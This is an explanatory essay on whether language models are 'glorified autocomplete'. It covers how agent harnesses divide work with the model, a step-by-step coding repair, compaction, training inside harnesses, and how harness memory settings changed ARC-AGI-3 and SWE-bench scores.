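In *LLMs and the ZPD*, Wallis (2026) thinks "glorified autocomplete" is a fair description of language models, but that autocomplete can do more than people expect. The paper begins with a well-known reply to the autocomplete label by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton said that to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said", and that there is no other way.

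Wallis describes a simulated robot vacuum cleaner in a maze. The robot remembers its past as a string of tokens, each recording which behaviours were possible at the time and which one it chose. In one sequence, it slept, went north, west, north and east, and then ate. To choose its next move, it looks for past sequences that resemble recent events, prefers those that led to eating, and repeats the step that came next. It has no map and no stored goal, yet it behaves as if it had planned a route. The simulation comes from an unpublished paper, and Wallis gives no measurements of how well it works.

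Wallis likewise thinks a language model that plays chess well might be completing the record of a good game without representing the pieces. That is possible, but good moves alone can't show whether it is true. The Othello model did represent the board, so autocomplete over a list of moves can involve more than he suggests. His robot is still evidence, at least in a simple setting, against Hinton's claim that understanding is the only way to predict well.

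Wallis says language models do "primitive thinking", a kind he also attributes to animals and toddlers. He contrasts it with using symbols to reason about things, which he believes children have to learn from adults. The ZPD in his title is the "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the interactions in which children learn this. If Wallis is right, a model can be autocomplete and also think in a limited way.

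### What the evidence can address

Tests can assess understanding in the sense of competence, though a single failure shows little. In one old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave the same answer even when users changed the story so that the mother had died. One critic called this "pure regurgitation".

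Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues compare such mistakes to the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily say two, without noticing that it was Noah. Nobody concludes from this that they can't understand questions. Repeated failures across many reworded versions of a question would be much stronger evidence against understanding, but only for the models and skills tested. The 2021 parrots paper cites tests in which models relied on accidental clues in the data, but those were early models such as BERT.

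Good answers are evidence of competence, but they don't by themselves show that a model's words are grounded or that it intends anything. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) goes further. It starts from plain observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and defends the view that ChatGPT has understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense.

Whether evidence can address grounded meaning depends on what connection with the world meaning is taken to require. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on behaviour. Researchers tested part of that condition in the experiments where they replaced a model's representation of Texas and the model named a different capital. If meaning requires perception or action, the relevant evidence is what a particular system can see and do. If it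 requires an intention to communicate, there is no agreed way to test a model for one.

The argument from training is strongest for conscious experience. A person's report of pain is normally good evidence that they are in pain. But a model has learned from text in which people describe their feelings, so it could produce the same report without feeling anything. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that this explanation plausibly competes with the idea that the model is conscious. This removes one reason to believe that models have experiences, but it doesn't show that they have none. To show that, a critic would need to know what experience requires, and researchers still disagree about basics such as whether it requires a body. A model's denial that it feels anything is no better evidence, because training can produce that too.

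## What does a harness do, and what does it leave to the model?

The last claim implied by "glorified autocomplete" is that the software around a model, called a harness, does the impressive part of the work. When an agent repairs software, the harness opens the files and runs the commands. Whether it also supplies the intelligence depends on whether the harness or the model works out which file to open and what to change. Following one repair step by step gives a fairly clear answer for a simple harness, but a less clear one when developers have trained the model inside a particular harness.

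### Three procedures

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, define a harness as three procedures. C builds the context, which is the text the model receives. U carries out the action the model requests, collects the result and updates the state. T determines when to stop. Until T gives the signal to stop, the harness repeats these steps:

context = C(state)

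output = a sample from model(context)

result, new state = U(state, output)

The state is everything the harness keeps track of, including the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. The model receives only what C selects from the state. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model keeps no memory between steps beyond what the harness puts back into the context.

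Even a simple chat window fits the definition. C joins the system prompt to the conversation, U displays the reply, and T stops the loop after one reply. In a coding agent, U can also change files, and the loop may run for hundreds of steps before T stops it.

### Tool calls are text

The context begins with a preamble made up of the system prompt and the tool definitions. A tool definition briefly describes what a tool does and what inputs it needs. For example, the editing tool in the harness built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs a file path, the old text and the new text. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the preambles of three coding harnesses and found about 800 tokens in the minimal research harness mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in the open-source product OpenCode, and 16,600 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

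To use a tool, the model writes tokens that name it and fill in its inputs. The harness parses this text and runs the matching code. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes how early versions of mini-SWE-agent searched the model's reply for a command and ran it. Newer versions use a standard tool-calling format, according to SWE-bench, but the model still produces the call one token at a time.

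A harness can't run a tool call that its parser can't read. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested a model that scored 52.6% in one harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. It scored 8.4% in another harness, OpenCode, because OpenCode's parser couldn't read the format of the model's tool calls.

### A repair in four steps

Suppose a shop charges £4.99 for delivery but nothing on orders of £50 or more. Its `shipping.py` file contains the line `if total > 50: return 0`. That line is wrong for an order of exactly £50, so a test of that case fails. A user asks an agent to fix the failing test.

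The agent's harness has one tool, which runs commands on the computer. The harness stops when a reply contains no command. The token counts are invented, though the preamble is about the size of mini-SWE-agent's.

| Step | What the model sees | What the model writes | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preamble (800 tokens) and request (50), 850 in all | A plan to run the tests, and the command `pytest` (40) | Runs the tests and adds their output (300), including `assert 4.99 == 0` |
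| 2 | Everything so far, 1,190 tokens | A note that a £50 order should have free delivery, and `cat shipping.py` (60) | Adds the contents of the file (400) |
| 3 | Everything so far, 1,650 tokens | A note that `>` should be `>=`, and `sed -i 's/total > 50/total >= 50/' shipping.py && pytest` (120) | Changes the file, runs the tests and adds their output (90), which shows a pass |
| 4 | Everything so far, 1,860 tokens | A summary of the repair, with no command (50) | Shows the summary to the user and stops |

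The model made every choice about the repair in the 270 tokens it wrote. The harness ran any command it found there and copied the output into the context. Once the context contained both the test result and the file, `>=` became a likely continuation, so predicting the next token and finding the fault were the same step.

The harness sent the whole history again at each step, so the model processed 5,550 tokens of input even though the final history is only 1,910 tokens long. Real repairs are much larger. When Liu and Han ran the model GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code on 45 hard problems, an average attempt took 88 steps of about 75,000 input tokens each, or 6.6 million in total. Providers charge less for repeated input because they can reuse most of the earlier computation.

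### When the history gets too long

A long history eventually fills the context window, so many harnesses use compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with something shorter. Fan and colleagues' harness does this in two stages. When the history reaches 60% of the usable window, the harness replaces long, old tool results with short placeholders. If the history is still above 85%, the same model summarizes the oldest steps. The harness keeps the preamble, the task and at least the last two steps word for word. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports that Claude Code compacts at about 80% of a 200,000-token window, and OpenAI's Codex CLI at about 90% of a 272,000-token one.

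Compaction can remove information the agent still needs. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) follows a Codex session much like the repair above. If compaction drops the test failure, the agent may lack the details it needs to fix the bug, and if it drops the decision about how to fix the bug, the agent may never make the change.

Some harnesses protect certain information from being lost in compaction. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads its system prompt and the project's main instruction file after compaction, and rereads up to five recently used files. Instructions that apply only to certain files are summarized with the rest of the conversation, then reloaded when the model next uses a matching file. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has the model check its summary for missing information, and *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found no other agent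 in its sample that did so.

Harnesses also deal with steps that go wrong. Fan and colleagues' harness returns error messages to the model as ordinary results, so the model can try something else. After five identical tool calls in a row, the harness adds a reminder to change approach, and after eight identical failing calls it ends the run.

Another common problem is a reply that reaches its length limit. When this happens, Claude Code asks the model to continue, while OpenCode does not. In one of Liu and Han's tests, 34 OpenCode runs ended partway through a reply, and 33 of them failed. But when Liu and Han added Claude Code's request to OpenCode and reran tasks that had failed this way, the success rate was 63%, compared with 59% without the request, a difference that could easily be chance.

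### Taking away tools, feedback and memory

Without tools, the model in the repair could still write `pytest`, but nothing would run it. The user would have to run the tests and paste in the results, as people do with a chatbot. The model might guess that the comparison was wrong, but it would not have seen the file.

A capable model can often manage with fewer tools, provided it still has some way to read and change files. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard problems, removing different tools from Claude Code. It solved 35 or 36 with all the tools, 34 without the command line, and 36 or 37 without the file-editing tools. Smaller models can be less flexible. When Fan and colleagues gave the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3 only the command line, it kept calling file tools that were no longer available. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, 66% of its runs ended after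 such calls.

Without feedback, the harness would run each command but wouldn't return the output. The model would have to edit `shipping.py` without seeing the file or the test failure, and it would have no information about whether the repair worked.

Experiments usually remove only part of the feedback. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) stopped Claude Code from running code, and its success rate on software repairs fell only from 64% to 63%. A model that can read `shipping.py` may not need to run it to notice the wrong comparison. The agents' own checks were also poor at catching mistakes, since at least 81% of the failed repairs had passed them. Better tests helped more in *ExecCritic* (2026), where GPT-5.6 solved 81.5% of SWE-bench Verified without test feedback, 85.7% with tests written by a model, and 89.7% with the benchmark's own tests for the fault.

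Without memory, the model would receive the same 850 tokens at every step. Nothing in them would show that it had already run the tests, so it would probably keep running them until the harness reached a step limit. Any changes to files would remain on the computer, but the model would have to reread the files to find them.

The problem is milder for a harness with memory but no compaction, whose runs can overflow the model's context window. Fan and colleagues found that with a 32,000-token window, 79% of runs on SWE-bench Verified overflowed, averaged over four models. With compaction, none overflowed, and the average success rate was 36 percentage points higher. With a 128,000-token window, compaction raised the success rate by less than 3 points. A tool for recovering removed text made almost no difference because the models rarely used it.

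### Who chooses the steps?

In the repair above, the model chose each step, but a programmer could have fixed the order in advance. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's distinction between workflows, which follow paths that programmers wrote, and agents, in which the model directs the process.

A workflow for the delivery bug might run the tests, put the output into a prompt and ask the model which file to examine. It would then put that file into a second prompt, ask for a fix, apply it and run the tests again. The model would still have to find the fault and write `>=`. But if the fault were in another file, the model could look there only if the programmer had built that step into the workflow.

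Agentless, a well-known workflow for software repair, always locates the fault, writes a repair and then validates it. Each call to the model starts with no conversation history, so Agentless doesn't need compaction. Barbaste and colleagues note that Agentless was competitive with agents on SWE-bench Lite, another set of software problems, so a model doesn't always need to choose its own steps.

In a workflow, the programmer supplies some of the intelligence, because the model doesn't have to find a strategy. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) measures how much a good strategy can add. Its system, DeskCheck, takes a model through fixed phases and instructs it to reason through the code in each one. With MiniMax-M3, DeskCheck solved 68% of a sample of problems, compared with 53% for mini-SWE-agent. When the researchers kept the phases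 but removed the explicit reasoning, DeskCheck's score fell to 53%. The useful part of the strategy was the instruction to reason, which the model had to carry out.

### A hundred lines and a full product

Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven harnesses. Mini-SWE-agent was the smallest, with a core of about 100 lines, while Claude Code had roughly half a million lines or more.

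| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | One, the command line | 43, including separate tools for reading and editing files |
| History | Keeps everything until the window is full | Compacts it automatically |
| Preamble | About 800 tokens | About 16,600 tokens |
| Safety | Limits on cost and steps | A permission system and an optional sandbox |
| Other agents | None | Can start further agents for parts of a task |

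Most of the extra code in the full products handles things like safety, the user interface and extensions. These are important to someone who lets an agent act on a real computer, but they don't help it find bugs.

A model can do well in a harness of 100 lines, which suggests that the harness doesn't supply the intelligence. SWE-agent's *mini swe agent*, the project's own description of such a harness, reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved about as many of the 45 hard problems in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code. Mini-SWE-agent's developers say that they put a lot of work into special tools for an earlier harness in 2024, and that better models made many of those tools unnecessary within a year.

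Changing the model while keeping the same harness has a large effect. With Fan and colleagues' harness and identical settings, the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3 solved 25% of SWE-bench Verified and the 550-billion-parameter version solved 66%.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a way that fits these results. The model supplies language understanding, reasoning, planning and proposed actions, and the harness supplies observations, carries out actions, stores the state and checks for failures.

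Zhang and colleagues argue that adaptation and error recovery are properties of the harness, because a model can't correct itself without the feedback the harness returns. The model does need that feedback, but in the delivery example the harness had no rule for getting from `4.99 == 0` to `>=`, so the model had to work out the correction itself.

A harness can help a weak model more than a strong one. Fan and colleagues tested a planning feature that asks the model to write a plan and then shows it that plan at every step. This raised the smallest Nemotron-3's score on SWE-bench Verified from 14% to 25%, largely by keeping the model working. The share of its runs that ended before it had edited anything fell from 69% to 28%. The three larger models, which mostly didn't have this problem, did no better with the feature.

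### Training inside a harness

Developers now train many models inside harnesses, so the two are less separate than the comparison so far has suggested. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning inside OpenHands, an open-source coding harness. The model uses the harness's tools to look for bugs, edit files and run tests, and its reward depends on whether the code compiles and passes the tests. This training makes successful sequences of tokens more likely, including the tool names and habits that work in OpenHands.

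A model trained this way can do much worse elsewhere. Thangarajah and colleagues tested Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, a model that its developers had trained on records of successful repairs in OpenHands, together with the instruction-tuned model they had started from. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Harness | Before this training | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | 24.5 points |
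| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 19.2 points |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 8.2 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 6.4 points |

The trained model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. It still beat the untrained version in all four harnesses, so it had learned more than OpenHands's conventions. But the measured benefit of the training ranged from 6 to 25 points, depending on the harness.

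Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the drop to the training, since scores varied less across harnesses before it. The training can't explain all of it, because the untrained model also lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3-32B, another model without such training, fell from 29% to 8%, a larger proportional loss than the trained model's. Differences in test conditions may also account for some of the gap, because the OpenHands scores in the table were previously published, while the researchers ran the other tests themselves.

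The pattern does appear elsewhere. In *Orchard* (2026), models solved 54% to 58% of problems in the harness used for their training but 19% to 28% in a different one. *CoTrace* (2026) developed a model and a harness together. One version of the model solved 35.0% of SWE-bench Lite in that harness but 24.7% in mini-SWE-agent, where it more often stopped without producing a repair.

How developers train a model affects how well its skills transfer to a new harness. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested models in a harness they had not trained in. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to imitate worked examples produced a valid submission 17.7% of the time, while a version trained with reinforcement learning did so 83.9% of the time.

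Training in several harnesses also helps. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training a model in a harness called ZeroClaw raised its score in Codex from 12.2% to 16.8%. Training it in three harnesses, including Codex, raised that score to 32.5%. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training in a variety of harnesses made models better at handling unfamiliar interfaces, keeping track of state and recovering from errors.

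Training has moved part of memory management into the model. According to *SWE-Milestone*, OpenAI trains the models in Codex to work across several context windows by summarising a session and continuing in a new one. The harness still triggers the summary and builds the new context, but how much information carries over depends partly on what the model has learned to include in the summary.

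## How did two memory settings change scores on ARC-AGI-3?

The harness determines how much of its own earlier work a model can see, and this can greatly affect its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. In July 2026 OpenAI changed two memory settings, and one of its models scored almost three times as high on the same games. In September the benchmark's makers tested a newer model at its highest effort level, and it scored 62.7% without such settings and 98.6% with them. The settings contained no information about the games.

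### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player presses a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. The player has to discover this, then plan several paths so that the ghosts hold switches open.

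The score depends on how many actions the model uses. For each level, ARC Prize takes the number of actions, h, that a typical successful first-time player needed, and compares it with the model's number, a:

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A model that uses twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. Suppose a model playing a six-level game matches the person on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and never finishes level 3. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/21, or 7%, where 21 is the sum of the six weights.

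People don't all score 100% either. When ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

ARC-AGI-3 has three sets of games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones, which have 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model on the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

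### What the harness discarded

ARC Prize's official harness is deliberately plain. Its prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and it gives the model no tools. The model's whole reply carries over to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes.

The model's private reasoning, which it writes before its reply and which users normally don't see, does not carry over to the next move. Suppose that at move 30 the model works out privately that a red square opens a door, then replies with only its next move. At move 31 it can see that move and the new board, but not its conclusion about the red square, so it has to work that out again.

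OpenAI found this when it looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). It also found that once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness cut off the oldest part. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most 42 boards, and many games take hundreds of moves.

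OpenAI then ran the public games with retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier moves, and with compaction instead of the cut-off.

| Games | Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Official | 13.3% |
| Public | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |

The two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The 7.8% score comes from the semi-private games, so comparing it with 38.3% would mix the effect of the settings with the difference between the two sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has this problem, because it compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games. Correcting for the difference is hard because the public games are easier according to the benchmark paper but harder according to ARC Prize's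 later testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's description.

The model reached the higher score with a sixth as many output tokens as it used for the lower one, so the settings didn't work by letting it think more. According to OpenAI, the model no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every move, so it thought less before each one and followed a strategy for longer.

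OpenAI was testing its own model and recommends the same settings to its customers, so it had an interest in the result. But ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the method. According to The Decoder, he said that general settings available to every customer were fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark were not. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered that acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

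### GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses

ARC Prize ran its own comparison in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the plain interface, which it calls the Standard harness, with the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that a developer designed for the model. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does.

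| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 points |

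Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raised the score by 54 points on average. Raising reasoning effort from none to max added 27.5 points on the Standard harness and 1.9 on the adapter. Astra with no reasoning effort on the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at max effort on the Standard harness.

The score rises 63.4 points from the bottom-left result (35.2%) to the top-right one (98.6%), but how much of that gain is due to effort and how much to the harness depends on which changes first. If effort is raised first, it accounts for 27.5 points and the harness for 35.9. If the harness is changed first, it accounts for 61.5 points and effort for 1.9. Both splits are correct because each change provides some of the gain that the other would have provided.

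The adapter's scores are also so close to 100% that more effort can't raise them much. Maximum effort cut the adapter's gap to 100% from 3.3 points to 1.4, a larger proportional reduction than on the Standard harness. But these differences are small and come from single runs, so the order of the adapter scores may be partly chance.

The adapter was 34% to 60% cheaper at every level. On the games both harnesses solved, it used 49% fewer tokens. A run still cost at least $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

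With the Standard harness, Astra's score oddly fell from 35.2% with no reasoning effort to 17.5% at low effort, then rose to 38.6% at medium. ARC Prize does not explain the drop. Its policy is to use a single run for each score, so chance may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. In Fox and colleagues' experiments, the average of five runs of another model had a 95% interval of ±3.5 points. That suggests an interval of very roughly ±11 points for the difference between two single runs, and Astra's score fell by almost 18 points.

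One possible explanation is that a model with reasoning switched off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that work may move into private reasoning, which the harness discards, and the model may not do enough extra thinking to make up for the loss. This is only a guess, but it would also fit the fact that scores didn't dip on the adapter.

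The model also matters a great deal. On the official harness, the best score on the semi-private games rose from 0.5% in March to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then 30.2% with Claude Opus 5 and 62.7% with Astra. Better harnesses can't explain that rise, because the interface stayed minimal throughout.

### Whose score is 99.9%?

After the launch, TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argued that the 99.9% belongs to "an assembled system", while OpenAI sells a model. The headline is right that the harness caused the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, but the harness didn't play the games. The adapter holds no rules, maps or strategies, and whatever it kept about a game came from the game or from Astra's earlier work. Retained reasoning could help only if Astra had first worked out something useful, such as what a switch did.

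The Standard harness also imposes a handicap that the human testers did not have. At move 31, they could remember what they had been thinking at move 30, whereas the model in effect has only its own notes. The testers had no notepad, but few people would choose to play with one if it meant forgetting all the thinking behind their notes.

There is still a good case for the Standard harness. The adapter is specific to the provider, and Astra's developer designed it to suit Astra. If two models used different companies' adapters, they would differ in memory systems as well as abilities, and a buyer couldn't tell which produced a higher score. ARC Prize also thinks a future system with general human-level intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the skill, and Astra was unusually good at it. In one game it wrote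 "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things, and it now reports both scores. The Standard score compares models under one minimal interface, while the adapter score measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter score is the better guide to what Astra can do, because it is closer to how people use the model. Astra's Standard score, 62.7%, is the right one to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses.

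The 99.9% is also the best of six single runs, which average 98.3%. These runs don't measure how far Astra's skill extends beyond this kind of game. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Training may have helped too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Astra came out even later, so it could also have been trained on similar puzzles.

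### Adding a log and code

PRO-LONG, the harness that Fox and colleagues built at Duke University, gives a model a memory and a way to search it with code. It writes every board, action and result to a log file without summarising anything, and the model can search that file even when it runs to 320,000 lines. The prompt is about 30 lines long and contains no strategy for particular games.

Fox and colleagues also ran the same coding agent without the log, though the agent could still write programs and save its own notes. On the public games, with at most 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. Across three models, the log added 18 points on average.

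They also kept the log and limited the tools:

| Tools available with the log | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| The above and Python | 38.3% |
| The above and writing or editing files | 41.2% |

So the log without code did about as well as code without the log, and the large gain came from having both. A game in which the player steers two blocks through a maze at once shows why. The agent wrote a program of the rules it had worked out and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. The agent scored 100% in all five runs with the log, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

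In that game, the model worked out the rules and wrote a program that did the searching. That was arguably harder than the search itself, but the adapter had no comparable tool. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, Astra also wrote separate programs for a maze, its combat rules and its moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the board. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers couldn't run code.

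An agent can have memory and code execution and still score poorly. OpenClaw, a general agent harness, had both and scored 5.2% on the public games in ARC Prize's own test, which is listed on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

Scores also depend on how researchers count attempts. PRO-LONG's highest score was 97.4%, with Anthropic's Fable 5. Fox and colleagues allowed the model 2,000 actions and counted the better of two attempts at the games they reran. A single attempt averaged 94.6%. Counting the best of five attempts raised GPT-5.5's score much more, from 41.2% to 60.1%.

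### Harnesses that contain knowledge of the games

A harness can also supply the answers. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released one that replays recorded human moves. According to the benchmark paper, it scores 100% on the public games without a model having to work anything out. ARC Prize therefore never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

Instructions about particular games are a less extreme case. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, by the agent software company Agno, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. Following a manual is a real ability, but ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can play the games without one.

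ARC Prize tested how well handcrafted harnesses work on new games. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with an early harness from the Duke team. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

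The paper concludes that performance on games a harness was built for does not carry over to unseen ones, but its example supports a weaker claim. The harness transferred to TR87, which was not one of its three target games, and failed completely on another unseen game. The 97.1% score also shows that Opus 4.6 could do much more than its official score of 0.5% suggested, at least on some games.

A newer paper, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, November 2026), also shows partial transfer. It describes a harness for a small open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Before the model chooses a move, ordinary code converts the grid into a list of objects and identifies which areas connect. It also generates a guess about what each object does and a one-move test of that guess. The code contains general knowledge about ARC-AGI-3 but no answers to particular games.

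Banwait's first harness, adapted from another team's, never scored above 0.27% on the competition's hidden games. The new one scored 16.53% on the hidden games and about 63% on the public ones, which means much of its advantage did not carry over to the hidden games. The time limit could explain some of the gap, because the competition allows nine hours for the whole hidden set, and an earlier run on the 25 public games had taken more than eight.

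### The Strands claim

Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building agents, reported an even higher score in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. It used Claude Opus 5 and compared the result with the model's official score of 30.16% to show "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness".

The 99.95% is the vendor's own figure and almost certainly comes from the public games. Strands Agents reports that its agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games", the size of the public set, while the 30.16% comes from the 55 semi-private games. Besides the company's standard kit, the harness used PRO-LONG's method, with a full log and the ability to run code. Opus 5 had neither in the official test.

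Opus 5 probably gained a lot from the harness. When it took the official record in July, models on the official harness had together solved only six of the 25 public games, while Strands Agents reports that its agent finished every level of all 25. But the difference between 30.16% and 99.95% doesn't measure that gain, because the two scores come from different games as well as different harnesses.

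## Does the model or the harness explain an agent's score?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same games, 62.7% and 98.6%, show that a harness can change a result a great deal. They don't show how often this happens, or whether the harness usually matters more than the model. In one experiment from 2026, the harness accounted for almost 90% of the variation in scores, and in another from that year, about 2%. Both figures can be right, because each depends on how much the models differed from one another and how much the harnesses did.

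### The case for the harness

Zhang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that the harness often affects an agent's score more than the model does. They limited this claim to long tasks and frontier models of similar ability. They concluded that a ranking of models can be misleading if it omits the harnesses used.

Zhang and colleagues' best-known example comes from SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software problems. In a standard harness called SEAL, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, and it reached 55.4% in a different harness, Claude Code. Changing the harness raised its score by 9.5 points, about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models. The numbers come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a vendor, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs for them.

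Terminal-Bench shows an even larger spread. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list nine leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6, with scores from 58.0% in Claude Code, the harness made by the model's own developer, to 79.8% in ForgeCode. Running out of time may explain part of such gaps. Guo and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 hit the time limit on 18.2% of attempts in one harness, Terminus 2, and 7.9% in another, Meta-Harness.

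Different teams built these entries with different budgets and amounts of tuning, so the leaderboards can't isolate what caused the differences in score. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment.

### Three models in three harnesses

They chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because a coding leaderboard had scored the three within a point of one another. They then built three harnesses. The minimal one kept the whole history, passed on raw error messages and did not retry failed tools. The improved one summarised old steps, brought back the relevant ones, offered fewer tools and retried after some failures. The full one added checks on the model's work, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. Each model attempted the same 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified twice in each harness, with a limit of 50 steps. These are the average percentages solved:

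| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The model averages are less than 2 points apart, while the harness averages are 10 points apart. To express this as shares, Zhang and colleagues split the variance, which is the average squared distance of the nine scores from their mean:

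total variance = variance of the model averages + variance of the harness averages + interaction

The interaction arises because a harness suits some models better than others. Scores in the full harness were 5.1 points above average, so without an interaction, GLM-5.1, which averaged 58.2, would have scored about 63.2 there. GLM-5.1 scored 65.5. Kimi K2.6 would have scored about 62.2 but scored 60.5.

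In this table, the model accounts for 0.56 of the total (3%), the harness for 16.67 (88%) and their interaction for 1.81 (9%).

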